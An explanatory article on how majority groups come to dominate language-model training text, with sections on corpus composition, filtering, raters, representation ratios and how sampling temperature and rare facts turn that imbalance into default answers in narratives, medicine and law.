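# Majority-group dominance in language model training data and its effects on narratives, health answers and legal answers

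## How language models learn from text, and what a majority group is

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, called the corpus, and its answers about history, medicine or law come mostly from that writing. Some groups write far more of the corpus than others, or are written about far more often. Some can leave their assumptions unstated because most of their readers share them. For example, Americans writing online about "the Supreme Court" rarely specify the country. Critics argue that this imbalance skews the models' answers and harms minority communities. Skew here means a systematic departure of a model's output from a stated baseline, in either direction.

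### How text gets into a chatbot

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training software shows the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Each token counts equally in that average, whoever wrote it, so a group that supplies ten times as much text as another has about ten times the weight.

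The model can still give answers other than the majority's, because its probabilities depend on the preceding text. A question about Dutch criminal procedure leads to different continuations from a question about a trial in Ohio. Errors are more likely when the question doesn't indicate the country. The assumption that fills this gap is the model's default. For example, an answer might mention a jury to a user in the Netherlands, which has no juries.

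*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a default that a model learned by accident. Every practice coding session kept the project files in a folder named "/workspace", and the model went on looking for that folder when the files were somewhere else. On tasks that did not give the location, it needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. This example involves no social group, but the argument about majorities depends on the same kind of effect, in which a model trained on uniform data fills in a missing detail with the usual one and disadvantages anyone who departs from the pattern.

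Pretraining text usually comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organization's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. The archive omits pages behind a login, and therefore much of social media, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Common Crawl (2024) has acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Developers then filter the crawl. The *K2-Horizon* team scored 7.75 billion web documents with three automatic quality classifiers, used each document's highest score, and built its training sets from the upper tiers. This kind of filtering gives more influence to the writing that classifiers rate highly, and to the people who write that way. C4, an earlier corpus filtered more crudely with lists of banned words and websites, leaned heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions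 for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

Developers also add specialist collections, and the choice of source can matter a good deal for medicine and law. The K2 team's list includes PubMed for biomedical research, FreeLaw for American court opinions, the US patent office and the proceedings of the European Parliament. It has no court records from Africa, Asia or Latin America. Other models generated about 10 trillion of the K2 corpus's 22 trillion tokens. If those models lean towards one group's assumptions, a model trained on their text can learn to do the same.

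Post-training turns the pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or another model. In preference optimization, people or an automatic judge pick the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. The datasets are usually far smaller than the pretraining corpus, but they can change a model's apparent opinions quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two popular sets of example answers and tracked their replies to 550 questions on eleven contested topics. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak within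 the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set, its neutrality hardly changed and its support for immigration rose by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because its answers came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that often gave noncommittal replies. If so, one company's policy on sensitive subjects influenced the finished model's stance more than a count of web pages would predict. Preference optimization changed little afterwards, because the winning and losing answers in the standard datasets expressed nearly the same values, but it did change the models once the researchers built pairs that differed in values. Who writes and rates the examples therefore matters, and these people aren't representative of humanity either. English accounted for 76% of the chatbot conversations sampled in *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), compared with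 an estimated 26% of internet users.

The company running a chatbot usually gives the model hidden instructions, which may set a tone, a country or a list of subjects to avoid. Many products also use software that searches the web or a private library and pastes the passages it finds into the prompt before the model answers. An American hospital's guidelines can reach a patient in Kenya this way even if they were never in the corpus. A skewed answer from a finished product could therefore come from the pretraining text, the example answers, the raters, the hidden instructions or the search results, and users cannot tell which from the answer alone.

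Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) traced one group through several of these layers in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, which compared American with British English using 1,813 matched pairs of words and spellings. American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora and all 21 post-training datasets they examined. On encyclopedic questions, GPT-4o's answers were in American English 79% of the time when the prompt asked simply for English, and still 45% of the time when it asked for British English. The same lean at every layer suggests that the training text shaped the output, but Nayeem and Rafiei did not retrain a model on balanced text, so that cause remains an inference. An unwanted American spelling harms hardly anyone, and whether the content of medical or legal answers shows a similar lean is a separate question.

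### Numerical majority and dominant group

"Majority" has two easily confused meanings. A numerical majority is a group that makes up more than half of a stated population. A dominant group is one that supplies, or is the subject of, most of the text in a corpus, whatever its share of the population. The two are often different groups.

Women are about half of humanity, and slightly more than half of the population in the United States and many other countries, but they often have a smaller presence in text than men. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys that put women and girls at between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's editors. Editor counts don't measure how much women write, let alone which opinions appear in the text, but they show how much the makeup of authors can differ from that of the population. An argument about unfairness to "minorities"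 in training data may well concern a group that is not a minority of the population.

English speakers are the reverse case. There are about 1.52 billion of them according to Wanyoike (2026), in *The most spoken languages worldwide*. That is less than a fifth of the world's people, yet English is by far the largest language on the web and usually makes up nearly half of a Common Crawl release. English speakers also differ among themselves. Many learned it as a second language, and the American lean that Nayeem and Rafiei found puts British, Indian and Nigerian conventions at a disadvantage.

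Han Chinese people make up more than nine tenths of China's population, but writers of English seem to be the dominant group by volume in the training text of Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, had openly available models generate 100,000 random passages each and identified the language of every passage, assuming that the output roughly mirrors the undisclosed training text. For Qwen 3, they estimated 73% English and 23% Chinese. Han authors very probably dominate the Chinese portion, including most of what the model has learned in Chinese about Tibetans or Uyghurs. But language is a poor guide to ethnicity, because Hui, Zhuang and Uyghur authors also write in Chinese, and the estimate does not separate their writing from that of Han authors. The dominant group may also depend on the language of the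 question, so a Uyghur user who asks in Chinese could encounter a different one from a Uyghur user who asks the same model in English.

A third notion is over-representation. A group is over-represented if its share of the corpus exceeds its share of a chosen baseline, such as the world's population, the product's users, or the people who have a disease. The same group can be over-represented relative to one baseline but not another.

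### The argument, premise by premise

Put at its most general, the case against majority dominance has four premises:

1. One group dominates the text that models learn from.
2. Models carry that dominance into their output.
3. The output serves minorities worse, in the narratives it offers, in medicine and in law.
4. This is unfair, and someone is answerable for it.

Each premise needs its own evidence. A model trained on a lopsided corpus can still produce balanced output if post-training counteracts the imbalance, or output skewed the opposite way if developers overcorrect. The American spelling default satisfies the second premise but gives little support to the third. The third premise also covers two kinds of harm, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed or left out, as when a history of a country omits some of its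 peoples. Allocative harm gives a group less of some good, such as pain treatment or legal protection. No measurement will settle the fourth premise, because someone has to decide whether fairness means the same answer for everyone, equally accurate answers for everyone, or space in the text in proportion to each group's size. They must also decide whether the duty falls on the organization that crawled the web, the developer or the hospital that bought the product.

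Bender and colleagues made the best-known early statement of the first two premises in a 2021 paper. They argued that web text over-represents "hegemonic" viewpoints, roughly those of people who already hold social power, and that the narrowing happens in steps. Young people and people in rich countries have more internet access. Harassment and uneven moderation drive others off the big platforms. Crawlers find well-linked pages more easily than, for example, the blogs where some older people write about ageism. Filters then remove more pages. The filter for the C4 dataset removed any page containing a word from a list of about 400, most of them sexual, and Bender and colleagues observed that banning "twink" also suppresses pages by and for gay people.

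"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" proposes a chain of plausible mechanisms, with surveys and documented filtering rules supporting several of the links. It reports no new experiments and does not count viewpoints in any corpus or compare them with opinion in the population, though it asserts that white supremacist and misogynistic views are overrepresented in the English data. It acknowledges that nobody had measured what else the filter for GPT-3's training text removed. The list of banned words used to filter C4 is partly evidence against the paper's conclusion, since it also includes a few white supremacist terms. For the link between training text and output, the paper relies on earlier studies of models such as BERT and GPT-2, which lacked the post-training that current assistants get. The paper gave the field a good hypothesis and a reason to document datasets, but it did not establish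 how large the effect is or whether it persists in today's products.

### Counterfactual audits and the noise floor

The most common test of the third premise in medicine is the counterfactual audit, which changes only the identity of the person in a prompt and compares the answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used this test on cases such as a 38-year-old with renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone. The model rates the patient's pain and recommends for or against a strong opioid, then does the same for an identical case with the patient's race or sex changed. In some runs, only the patient's name suggested their identity, because an explicit label might make a model answer more cautiously.

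Chatbots normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different decision on a second run. If a model recommends an opioid for a White man but not for an otherwise identical Black woman, the difference may be due to chance rather than bias. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, gave a clinical model the same heart case twice, and it recommended intensive care only the first time. A model's noise floor is how often it changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. They found noise floors from 2.5% to 23.7%, depending on the model, so an audit in which 10% of decisions change with the patient's race could indicate serious bias or only random variation.

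A model can treat two patients differently even when its flip rate is no higher than the floor. Suppose it sends a White patient to intensive care in 50% of runs and a Black patient with the same symptoms in 60%. Two runs for the White patient will disagree half the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the floor is 50%. If we compare one run for each patient, only the White patient goes to intensive care in 20% of pairs (0.5 × 0.4), and only the Black patient in 30% (0.6 × 0.5). The flip rate is therefore also 50%, despite the ten-point gap between the patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues prove that the expected flip rate is the average of the two patients' floors plus the square of the difference between their probabilities of being sent to intensive care, so a small difference adds very little. They propose checking the direction of the flips. Pure noise should produce flips equally often in each direction,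 but here they split 30 to 20, which a standard statistical test will detect with enough cases.

Even a well-run audit of this kind can only find differences between answers, so it can miss an effect of majority-group dominance. If a model gives every patient the same advice, and that advice is based on studies of one population and suits the others badly, the audit will show no difference.

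## Which groups are over-represented in training text, and against what baseline

The first premise of the argument is that one group dominates the training text. To test it, a researcher has to decide whether to count text written by a group, text about the group, or text that expresses its members' views, since these can be quite different.

Counting pages in a group's language can be a poor measure of how much text expresses the group's views. For Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people of north-western China, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supply 17.8% of the pages in FineWeb-2, a large open collection of web text in languages other than English. The figure for Chinese is only 0.2%, because there is so much other writing in Chinese. If a Uyghur journalist at a state newspaper wrote an article in Uyghur about life in Xinjiang that repeated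 the government's position, the count would include it, though it may not express what most Uyghurs, or even the journalist, think. The count would miss a page of interviews with Uyghur exiles published in English by a foreign human rights group, which would contain the views of several Uyghurs even though none of them wrote it.

Researchers mostly count languages, because software can identify a page's language far more reliably than its author's ethnicity or opinions. These counts are useful, but they don't measure how common different viewpoints are.

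### The representation ratio

A simple way to express over-representation is the representation ratio:

representation ratio = group's share of the corpus ÷ group's share of the baseline

English was the main language of 40.58% of the web pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 release, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). The world's 1.52 billion English speakers are about 18.3% of its 8.3 billion people. Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio of about 2.2, and any ratio above 1 means over-representation. Counting only the 370 million or so native speakers raises the ratio to about 9.

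English may not be over-represented in training text when the baseline is the people who use the models. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). English users are therefore under 50%, so the ratio of English's share of Common Crawl to its share of users is above 0.81. If 45% of users mainly wrote in English, the ratio would be 0.9 and English would be slightly under-represented. English has a larger share in collections of conversations, which count a talkative user many times. It makes up 61.8% of *ShareChat* (2025), which gathers chats that people chose to share, and 58.3% of prompts in *Search Arena* (2025), a site where visitors compare models that search the web.

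A finished training mix can be much more English than Common Crawl, which is raw material. Meta trained its 2023 model Llama 2 on data that was 89.7% English, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025).

| Baseline | English share of baseline | Ratio for Common Crawl | Ratio for Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population, native speakers only | 4.5% | 9.1 | 20 |
| World population, all speakers | 18.3% | 2.2 | 4.9 |
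| Internet users | 25.9% | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT users, June 2026 | under 50% | over 0.8 | over 1.8 |
| Search Arena prompts | 58.3% | 0.7 | 1.5 |

English is over-represented in Llama 2's data on every one of these baselines. For Common Crawl, the answer depends on which one we pick.

The user baseline is seriously flawed because the models' own failings help determine who uses them. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sampled 54,841 people who used Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot in 2024. English was heavily over-represented among users in Africa and Asia, and the languages that models handled badly were especially scarce. A Hausa speaker who switches to English after getting poor answers in Hausa counts as an English user, and one who gives up isn't counted. Poor performance in Hausa therefore makes an English-heavy corpus look better matched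 to the model's users. The user baseline is reasonable for judging whether a product suits its current customers, but it is a poor test of whether the technology excludes a group.

A corpus written mostly by men under-represents women against the user baseline too. OpenAI estimates that people with typically feminine names now account for most ChatGPT use, excluding names it could not classify.

A high ratio of text share to population share also doesn't make a group dominant. Czech accounts for 1.15% of Common Crawl, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models. Czech has roughly 11 million speakers, so its ratio is more than 8, far above that of English. But nearly 99% of the pages are in other languages, so Czech assumptions have little chance of becoming a model's default in those languages. A group's plain share of the text is a better guide than the ratio to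 whose habits a model is likely to pick up.

### Languages, countries and authors

Some other languages are close to parity on the all-speakers baseline. The July 2026 percentages that Mortazavi and colleagues report give Turkish a ratio of about 1.2 and Persian about 0.7. Arabic is much lower, at about 0.16, because some 335 million people use its standard form but it accounts for only 0.65% of pages. Tagalog is lower still, at 0.01, but this is partly misleading because, as *M-GATE* points out, people in the Philippines mostly write online in English. Filipino authors are in the corpus, but in a count by language they are counted under English, along with Americans.

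The counts are rough. Common Crawl uses an automatic detector that can identify 160 languages, a small fraction of the world's total, and reports only the main language of each page. W3Techs, which counts websites instead of pages, put English at 49.6% in the same month. OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT-ENGLISH@WEB* argues that W3Techs overstates English because its software can misclassify a site in another language as English because of an English summary, a few buttons or an error message. It suggests that outright misclassification could amount to around 10%. Neither source counts tokens, which determine how much weight a language carries in training.

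Differences among non-English languages can be larger than the gap between English and the rest. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, lists each language's share of documents in FineWeb-2. Russian has the largest share at 13.3%, followed by Mandarin at 12.7% and German at 9.4%. Japanese has 8.2% and Standard Arabic 1.3%, although Arabic has more than twice as many speakers. Japanese therefore has about 17 times as many documents per speaker as Arabic.

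Datasets that people build and share appear to lean further towards English than the raw web does. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, examined the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for models and datasets. English-only datasets made up 57% of the volume, and multilingual datasets that include English added another 30%. By comparison, 42% of Common Crawl pages are in English. The Hub's language tags named 7,934 languages, but 96% of these appeared only in multilingual datasets, usually in just a few. Many uploaders don't tag a language, so the percentages describe only part of the site.

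Countries are harder to measure than languages. Common Crawl sorts pages by the ending of the web address, such as .de for Germany. In 2026, European endings accounted for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9% and African ones for 0.6%, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. The data put North America at only 1.6%, which is too low because American sites mostly use .com, and the 45% of pages on .com and .net have no location in the data. If we leave out every page without a regional ending, Africa's share is still only 1.3%, about 0.07 times its share of the world's population. Africa's share of all pages is up from 0.17% in 2015, though changes in how Common Crawl selects pages could explain part of the rise.

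The evidence on individual authors is older and thinner. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* cites work from 2021 and 2023 for the claim that younger men produce a disproportionate share of web text. Surveys that Bender and colleagues cite imply that women's share of Wikipedia editors is about 0.18 to 0.3 times their share of the world population. But Wikipedia is a small part of most corpora. The Wikipedia release that Nayeem and Rafiei examined has 4.3 billion tokens, while Falcon RefinedWeb, a web corpus they also examined, has 600 billion.

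Reddit users indirectly influenced GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, because OpenAI built its training text from pages they had linked to and upvoted. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. Young men therefore did much of the choosing, whether or not they wrote the pages. An author count would miss this influence, since a page written by an elderly woman would be counted as hers even if young men had selected it.

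### Medical and legal text

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) describes HC4, a specialist medical collection of 89 billion tokens. More than 99% of it consists of journal articles, abstracts and preprints. Clinical guidelines, which tell doctors what to do for ordinary patients, account for about 0.03%. The collection includes only English documents whose licences permit commercial use, so it excludes studies written in other languages, such as Chinese or Portuguese.

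Researchers who publish in English write the medical studies in training text, but those studies describe the patients who enrolled in them. For a question about a disease, the sensible baseline is the people who have that disease. Researchers have compared mentions of race and disease in the Pile, an older open corpus, with actual rates. Counting languages or authors' countries can't replace that comparison, because a laboratory in Boston may study patients in Uganda.

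HC4 lists no clinical notes among its sources. Hospitals rarely release them, for good privacy reasons, so researchers depend on the few that do. The best-known public collection, MIMIC, comes from a single hospital in Boston. Medical imaging data showed a similar concentration earlier. Stanford HAI's *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020) summarizes a review of more than 70 studies that trained diagnostic algorithms on American patients. Most of the data came from California, Massachusetts and New York, and most of the other 47 states contributed little or nothing. The review covered scans, so it isn't direct evidence about notes, but the uneven access to American patient data it found is a reason to suspect that notes are similarly concentrated.

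The legal text available for training depends on which courts publish their decisions in machine-readable form. The United States has an unusually large supply. Harvard's law library scanned about 40 million pages of American court decisions, and FreeLaw offers millions more documents. The K2 team's legal collections include no African or Asian courts, so Kenyan and Indian courts have zero representation in them against any baseline. Some of those courts' judgments presumably reach the model through the general web crawl, but it is unclear how many.

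In *Bias in Legal Data for Generative AI*, Sargeant and Magnusson argue that developers need to examine case law more critically before they build legal tools from it. One reason is that a judge writes the opinion about a defendant, whose own account survives only as the judge summarizes it. A minority group could therefore have a high ratio in criminal case law, measured by how often it is the subject, while few of its members' own words appear there. Published opinions are also a poor sample of people's dealings with the law. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, usually with no published opinion, and a tenant who leaves without contesting an eviction generates no case law.

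A language with plenty of text can still have little of these specialist kinds. Persian has a corpus of 72.9 billion tokens, but Mortazavi and colleagues point out that a corpus can be full of news, blogs and web pages and contain few clinical notes or contracts. A ratio of 0.7 for the whole language is therefore weak evidence of whether a model was trained on much Persian medical or legal text.

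### How filters change the shares

The figures for Common Crawl describe text before filtering. A typical pipeline for an English corpus identifies each page's language, removes pages with banned words, and then scores the rest for quality, and each step can reduce a group's share of the text.

Language-identification software gives each page a probability of being English, and the developer discards pages below a cut-off. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which minority varieties of English get lower scores and disappear from the corpus, so the resulting model handles them badly. The error is easy to overlook because the discarded pages are labelled "not English". Better tests may help. In early 2026, Common Crawl and its partners released CommonLID, a set of more than 350,000 lines of web text in 109 languages for checking this kind of software.

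A blocklist is a cruder kind of filter. When Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4 in 2021, they found that its blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English and about 6% of those in White-aligned English. If a filter keeps a fraction *a* of one group's pages and a fraction *b* of another's, it multiplies the first group's size relative to the second by *a*/*b*. For C4 that ratio is 0.58/0.94, or about 0.62, so the blocklist reduced the amount of African American English relative to White-aligned English by more than a third.

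The losses from successive filters compound. If a quality classifier then kept 10% of the African American English pages and 15% of the others (invented figures), the remaining weight would fall from 0.62 to about 0.41. Both filters can have this effect without using race as a criterion. A classifier trained on encyclopedias and textbooks as examples of good writing will tend to give informal dialect low scores, even when the content is sensible.

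Developers have since largely replaced word lists with trained classifiers, but the problem seems to have persisted. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters on African American Language, first on text already in a web corpus and then on dialogues, hip hop lyrics and social media posts. Most of the filters were more likely to keep White Mainstream English. African American Language made up at most 0.18% of the documents in any corpus the study examined. That is far below the Black share of the American population, around 14%, but this baseline is too high because not all Black Americans speak the dialect, and those who do often write in standard English. The filter results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on any baseline.

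Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English models and tested the filtering methods described in them. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups less visible in the data. Fewer mentions aren't always a loss for a group, and comparing counts of group names before and after filtering doesn't show whether the group's own views have gained or lost share. If the deleted pages about gay people were mostly abuse, gay people's own views make up more of the remaining text about them, but if the pages came from their own forums, those views make up less.

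Filtering is also unequal across languages. For 20 large languages in FineWeb-2, including Japanese, the *Apertus* team kept only the 10% or 33% of documents that a classifier scored highest for quality, and it sampled the remaining languages, including Korean, at random.

### Who writes and rates the examples

Open post-training datasets are even more heavily English than the web. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) measured two popular ones, Tulu and SmolTalk, both of which are overwhelmingly English. English accounted for 95.4% of Tulu's samples, followed by Russian at 1.5%. On the all-speakers baseline, Tulu's ratio for English is about 5.2, more than twice Common Crawl's. However, maths problems are the largest category of English samples in Tulu, so much of this imbalance has little to do with values or culture.

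Ratings come from two different pools of people. The first is volunteers who try chatbots on public comparison sites. In the 600 conversations that *Whose Facts Count?* sampled from one such site, 1.8% were in Chinese, compared with Chinese speakers' 19.4% share of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. Volunteer pools can also over-represent a language unexpectedly. In *Search Arena*, 11.8% of the prompts were in Russian, more than four times Russian speakers' share of the world's population.

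*compar:IA* (2026) reports that 89% of the around 400,000 prompts collected by the French government's own comparison site are in French, and under 9% are in English. This suggests that the skew toward English in other prompt pools depends a good deal on who runs them and where they advertise.

The second pool is paid workers, many of whom live far from the companies that use their labour. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and those who answered a voluntary survey came mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, 77 men and 57 women, most aged between 20 and 40. Their most common task was labelling data, and 33 had verified user preferences. Fifty-one said they had worked directly for OpenAI. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540.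 The researchers recruited through a workers' collective, so the sample may not be typical of Kenyan data workers, let alone data workers elsewhere.

Companies give paid raters written instructions about what makes an answer good, and a worker who ignores them risks losing the job, so ratings by Kenyans don't necessarily give Kenyan views a large influence on chatbots. Like the state newspaper's article by a Uyghur, the ratings may not express the views of the people who produced them. Volunteers on comparison sites follow only their own taste, so their ratings are probably closer to what they actually think.

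### What developers disclose

Calculating a ratio for a particular model requires knowing what data it was trained on. Fully open projects such as K2 and Apertus publish enough for outsiders to check. Meta gave a language breakdown for Llama 2, and for Llama 3 it disclosed that 8% of the data was multilingual. *Do You Know About My Nation?* lists the exact mix for Mistral's models as unknown and the details for GPT-4 as not public. The same gap affects newer models such as Qwen 3, whose mix Takase and Honda had to estimate from its output.

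OpenAI now publishes data on the languages of its users, so outsiders can estimate each language's share of users. They can't estimate its share of GPT-4's training text, which they would also need to calculate the ratio between the two.

A breakdown of training text by language would give only limited evidence of which groups are over-represented. Developers often repeat text they consider valuable several times during training, so a source's share of the stored corpus can differ from its share of the text used in training. Language tables don't show whether the writers were women, how many of the "English" pages came from India, or which court wrote a judgment. They also leave out the paid raters, whose nationality and instructions may affect an answer about immigration more than another billion web pages would.

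Researchers can measure the make-up of open corpora in detail, and they can measure the answers of the closed models that most people use, but they can rarely measure both the training text and the answers of the same model. When a closed model's medical or legal answers are skewed, its critics have to use a corpus such as C4 or Common Crawl as a proxy for its actual training text.

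## How a majority in the data becomes the model's default

A model trained on a corpus dominated by one group does not necessarily treat that group as the norm, because training and sampling can preserve, exaggerate or shrink the proportions in the text. Five mechanisms could make the majority in the data the default in the model's answers. They depend on different features of the text and the ratings, so fixing one may not fix the others.

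### Matching frequencies and exaggerating them

The question "When does the tax year end?" has different answers in different countries. Suppose that when training passages answer it without naming a country, 70% assume the United States, 20% the United Kingdom and 10% somewhere else. Pretraining pushes the model towards the same proportions. If p is how often an answer occurs in the text and q is the probability the model gives it, the average loss is

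−Σ p log q

and it is lowest when q equals p for every answer. A model that gives the three answers 70%, 20% and 10% has a loss of 0.80, using natural logarithms. One that gives them 91%, 7% and 2% has a loss of 0.99. Pretraining therefore penalizes a model for exaggerating the majority as well as for ignoring it.

Real models seem to come fairly close to this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if scaling some of a model's probabilities up or down would lower its loss, training would normally make that change. They reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model's probabilities matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

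The exaggeration can come when the model writes. Its operator sets a temperature, T, which controls how random the choice of words is. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula:

new probability of x = q(x)^(1/T) ÷ Σ q(x′)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the options. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the software squares each probability, giving 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and then divides by their total of 0.54. The United States now gets about 91%, the United Kingdom 7% and the rest 2%.

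There is a reason to like low temperatures. If the users come from the three places in the same proportions as the text, and we treat "elsewhere" as a single country, the share of users who get the right answer rises as the temperature falls:

| Temperature | US answer | UK answer | Answer for elsewhere | Users answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 44% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 54% |
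| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 65% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

A developer who looks only at average accuracy would choose the bottom row, where every American gets the right answer and nobody else does. Small groups also lose more when they are fragmented. If "elsewhere" is really ten countries with 1% each, a temperature of 0.5 cuts their combined share to about 0.2%, rather than 2%. (Temperature acts on one token at a time, so these figures are exact only when a single token settles the country.)

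Other sampling choices can have a similar effect. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. The protagonists' gender closely followed the models' own probabilities when the temperature was 1, one token was filled in per step, and the rule for choosing blanks ignored identity. In a third model, LLaDA-1.5, three different rules multiplied the log-odds of the protagonist's gender by about 1.5 to 1.8. Two of them also produced a female protagonist only about 34% and 37% of the time when the model's probabilities were even.

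Frequency matching doesn't fully explain how finished models answer when a question doesn't name a country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions like the one about the tax year, in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, about half of the responses gave the American answer. Coincidence would account for 26%, since some countries share the American answer. Among countries that share a language, the models favoured the larger ones, but a country's representation followed the logarithm of its population (R² = 0.41) better than the population itself (R² = 0.14). If the amount of text about a country grows in line with its population, the models favoured larger countries less strongly than frequency matching predicts. The researchers didn't count the training text, so we can't tell whether this weaker preference came from the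 text or the models.

Models trained to follow instructions gave the American answer more often than their pretrained versions did, but they treated countries that share a language more evenly. This is probably because they listed answers from several countries and tended to include the United States even when the question was in Korean.

The simplest remedy is for the user to name the country or for the model to ask which one they mean. Naming the country usually works, but Mor-Lan and colleagues found that when models still got questions that named the country wrong, the American answer made up a larger share of the errors for more accurate models than for less accurate ones.

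Raising the temperature restores some variety, but it can't change which answer is the most likely, because raising every probability to the same power preserves their order. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama 3.3 compared 15 countries at six temperatures from 0 to 1, and the average country's rank moved by about half a place at most. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models that simulated survey respondents concentrated their answers on a few options at low temperatures and did so much less at higher ones, although one model stayed too uniform throughout. Higher temperatures also make the text more erratic. Having a model reason in a mixture of languages may be a better way to add variety. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), this gave about as much diversity at a temperature of 1 as reasoning in English gave at 2.

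Even at a temperature of 1, a model may not reproduce the proportions of its original training text, because post-training may already have shifted probability toward the likeliest outputs. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests this may be why two families of models responded differently to temperature in a test of political opinions.

### Facts that appear only once

A model's default depends on each group's share of the training text, but its recall of a particular fact depends more on how many times that fact appears. If a developer doubles the corpus with more text of the same kind, the 70/20/10 split stays the same, but the corpus contains about twice as many mentions of each Kenyan statute. A larger corpus can therefore improve a model's recall of facts about small groups without making the model any more likely to treat those groups as the default.

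Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A fact is a singleton if the training text states it exactly once. If s is the number of singletons divided by the number of training statements, N, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who showed that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If a fifth of the statements appear exactly once, roughly a fifth of future questions will be about birthdays that the text never gave, and a calibrated model will guess them.

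Suppose that singletons make up 5% of the birthday statements about American politicians and 40% of those about politicians from a small Pacific country. By Turing's estimate, the expected error rates are then at least about 5% and 40%, even if the text contains no prejudice. The theorem guarantees less than this because it subtracts two correction terms. Together they come to about 2 percentage points with 100 million statements, but about 91 points with 10,000, which leaves no guarantee at all. Turing's estimate is still a sensible guide for small groups.

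The bound also doesn't apply to facts that follow a pattern. A model can work out a good deal about the kidneys of a patient from a rarely mentioned people by applying general physiology, but it can't work out the deadline for an appeal in Samoa from the deadlines in other countries. This suggests that rarity should reduce accuracy more in law, where much of the content is arbitrary and local, than in the parts of medicine that are the same for everyone.

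Larger models haven't removed the problem. In a test in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B helped write short biographies, and the accuracy of the claims levelled off substantially lower for rarely mentioned people than for famous ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the wider research and reports persistent failures on rare facts, including cultural ones, even as average performance has improved.

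The content of these errors can also favour the majority. According to *RPDR* (2026), models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. A model that has only partly learned a small jurisdiction's rule may give a large jurisdiction's rule instead. It would then look as if the model had assumed the larger jurisdiction by default, even if the user had named the right country.

Looking facts up is the most direct remedy. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the bound, argues that consulting a database while generating text can help even if the database contains only facts from the training text. The model can then retrieve a fact that appeared once in training and that it did not memorize. The database does not help with facts that nobody put online.

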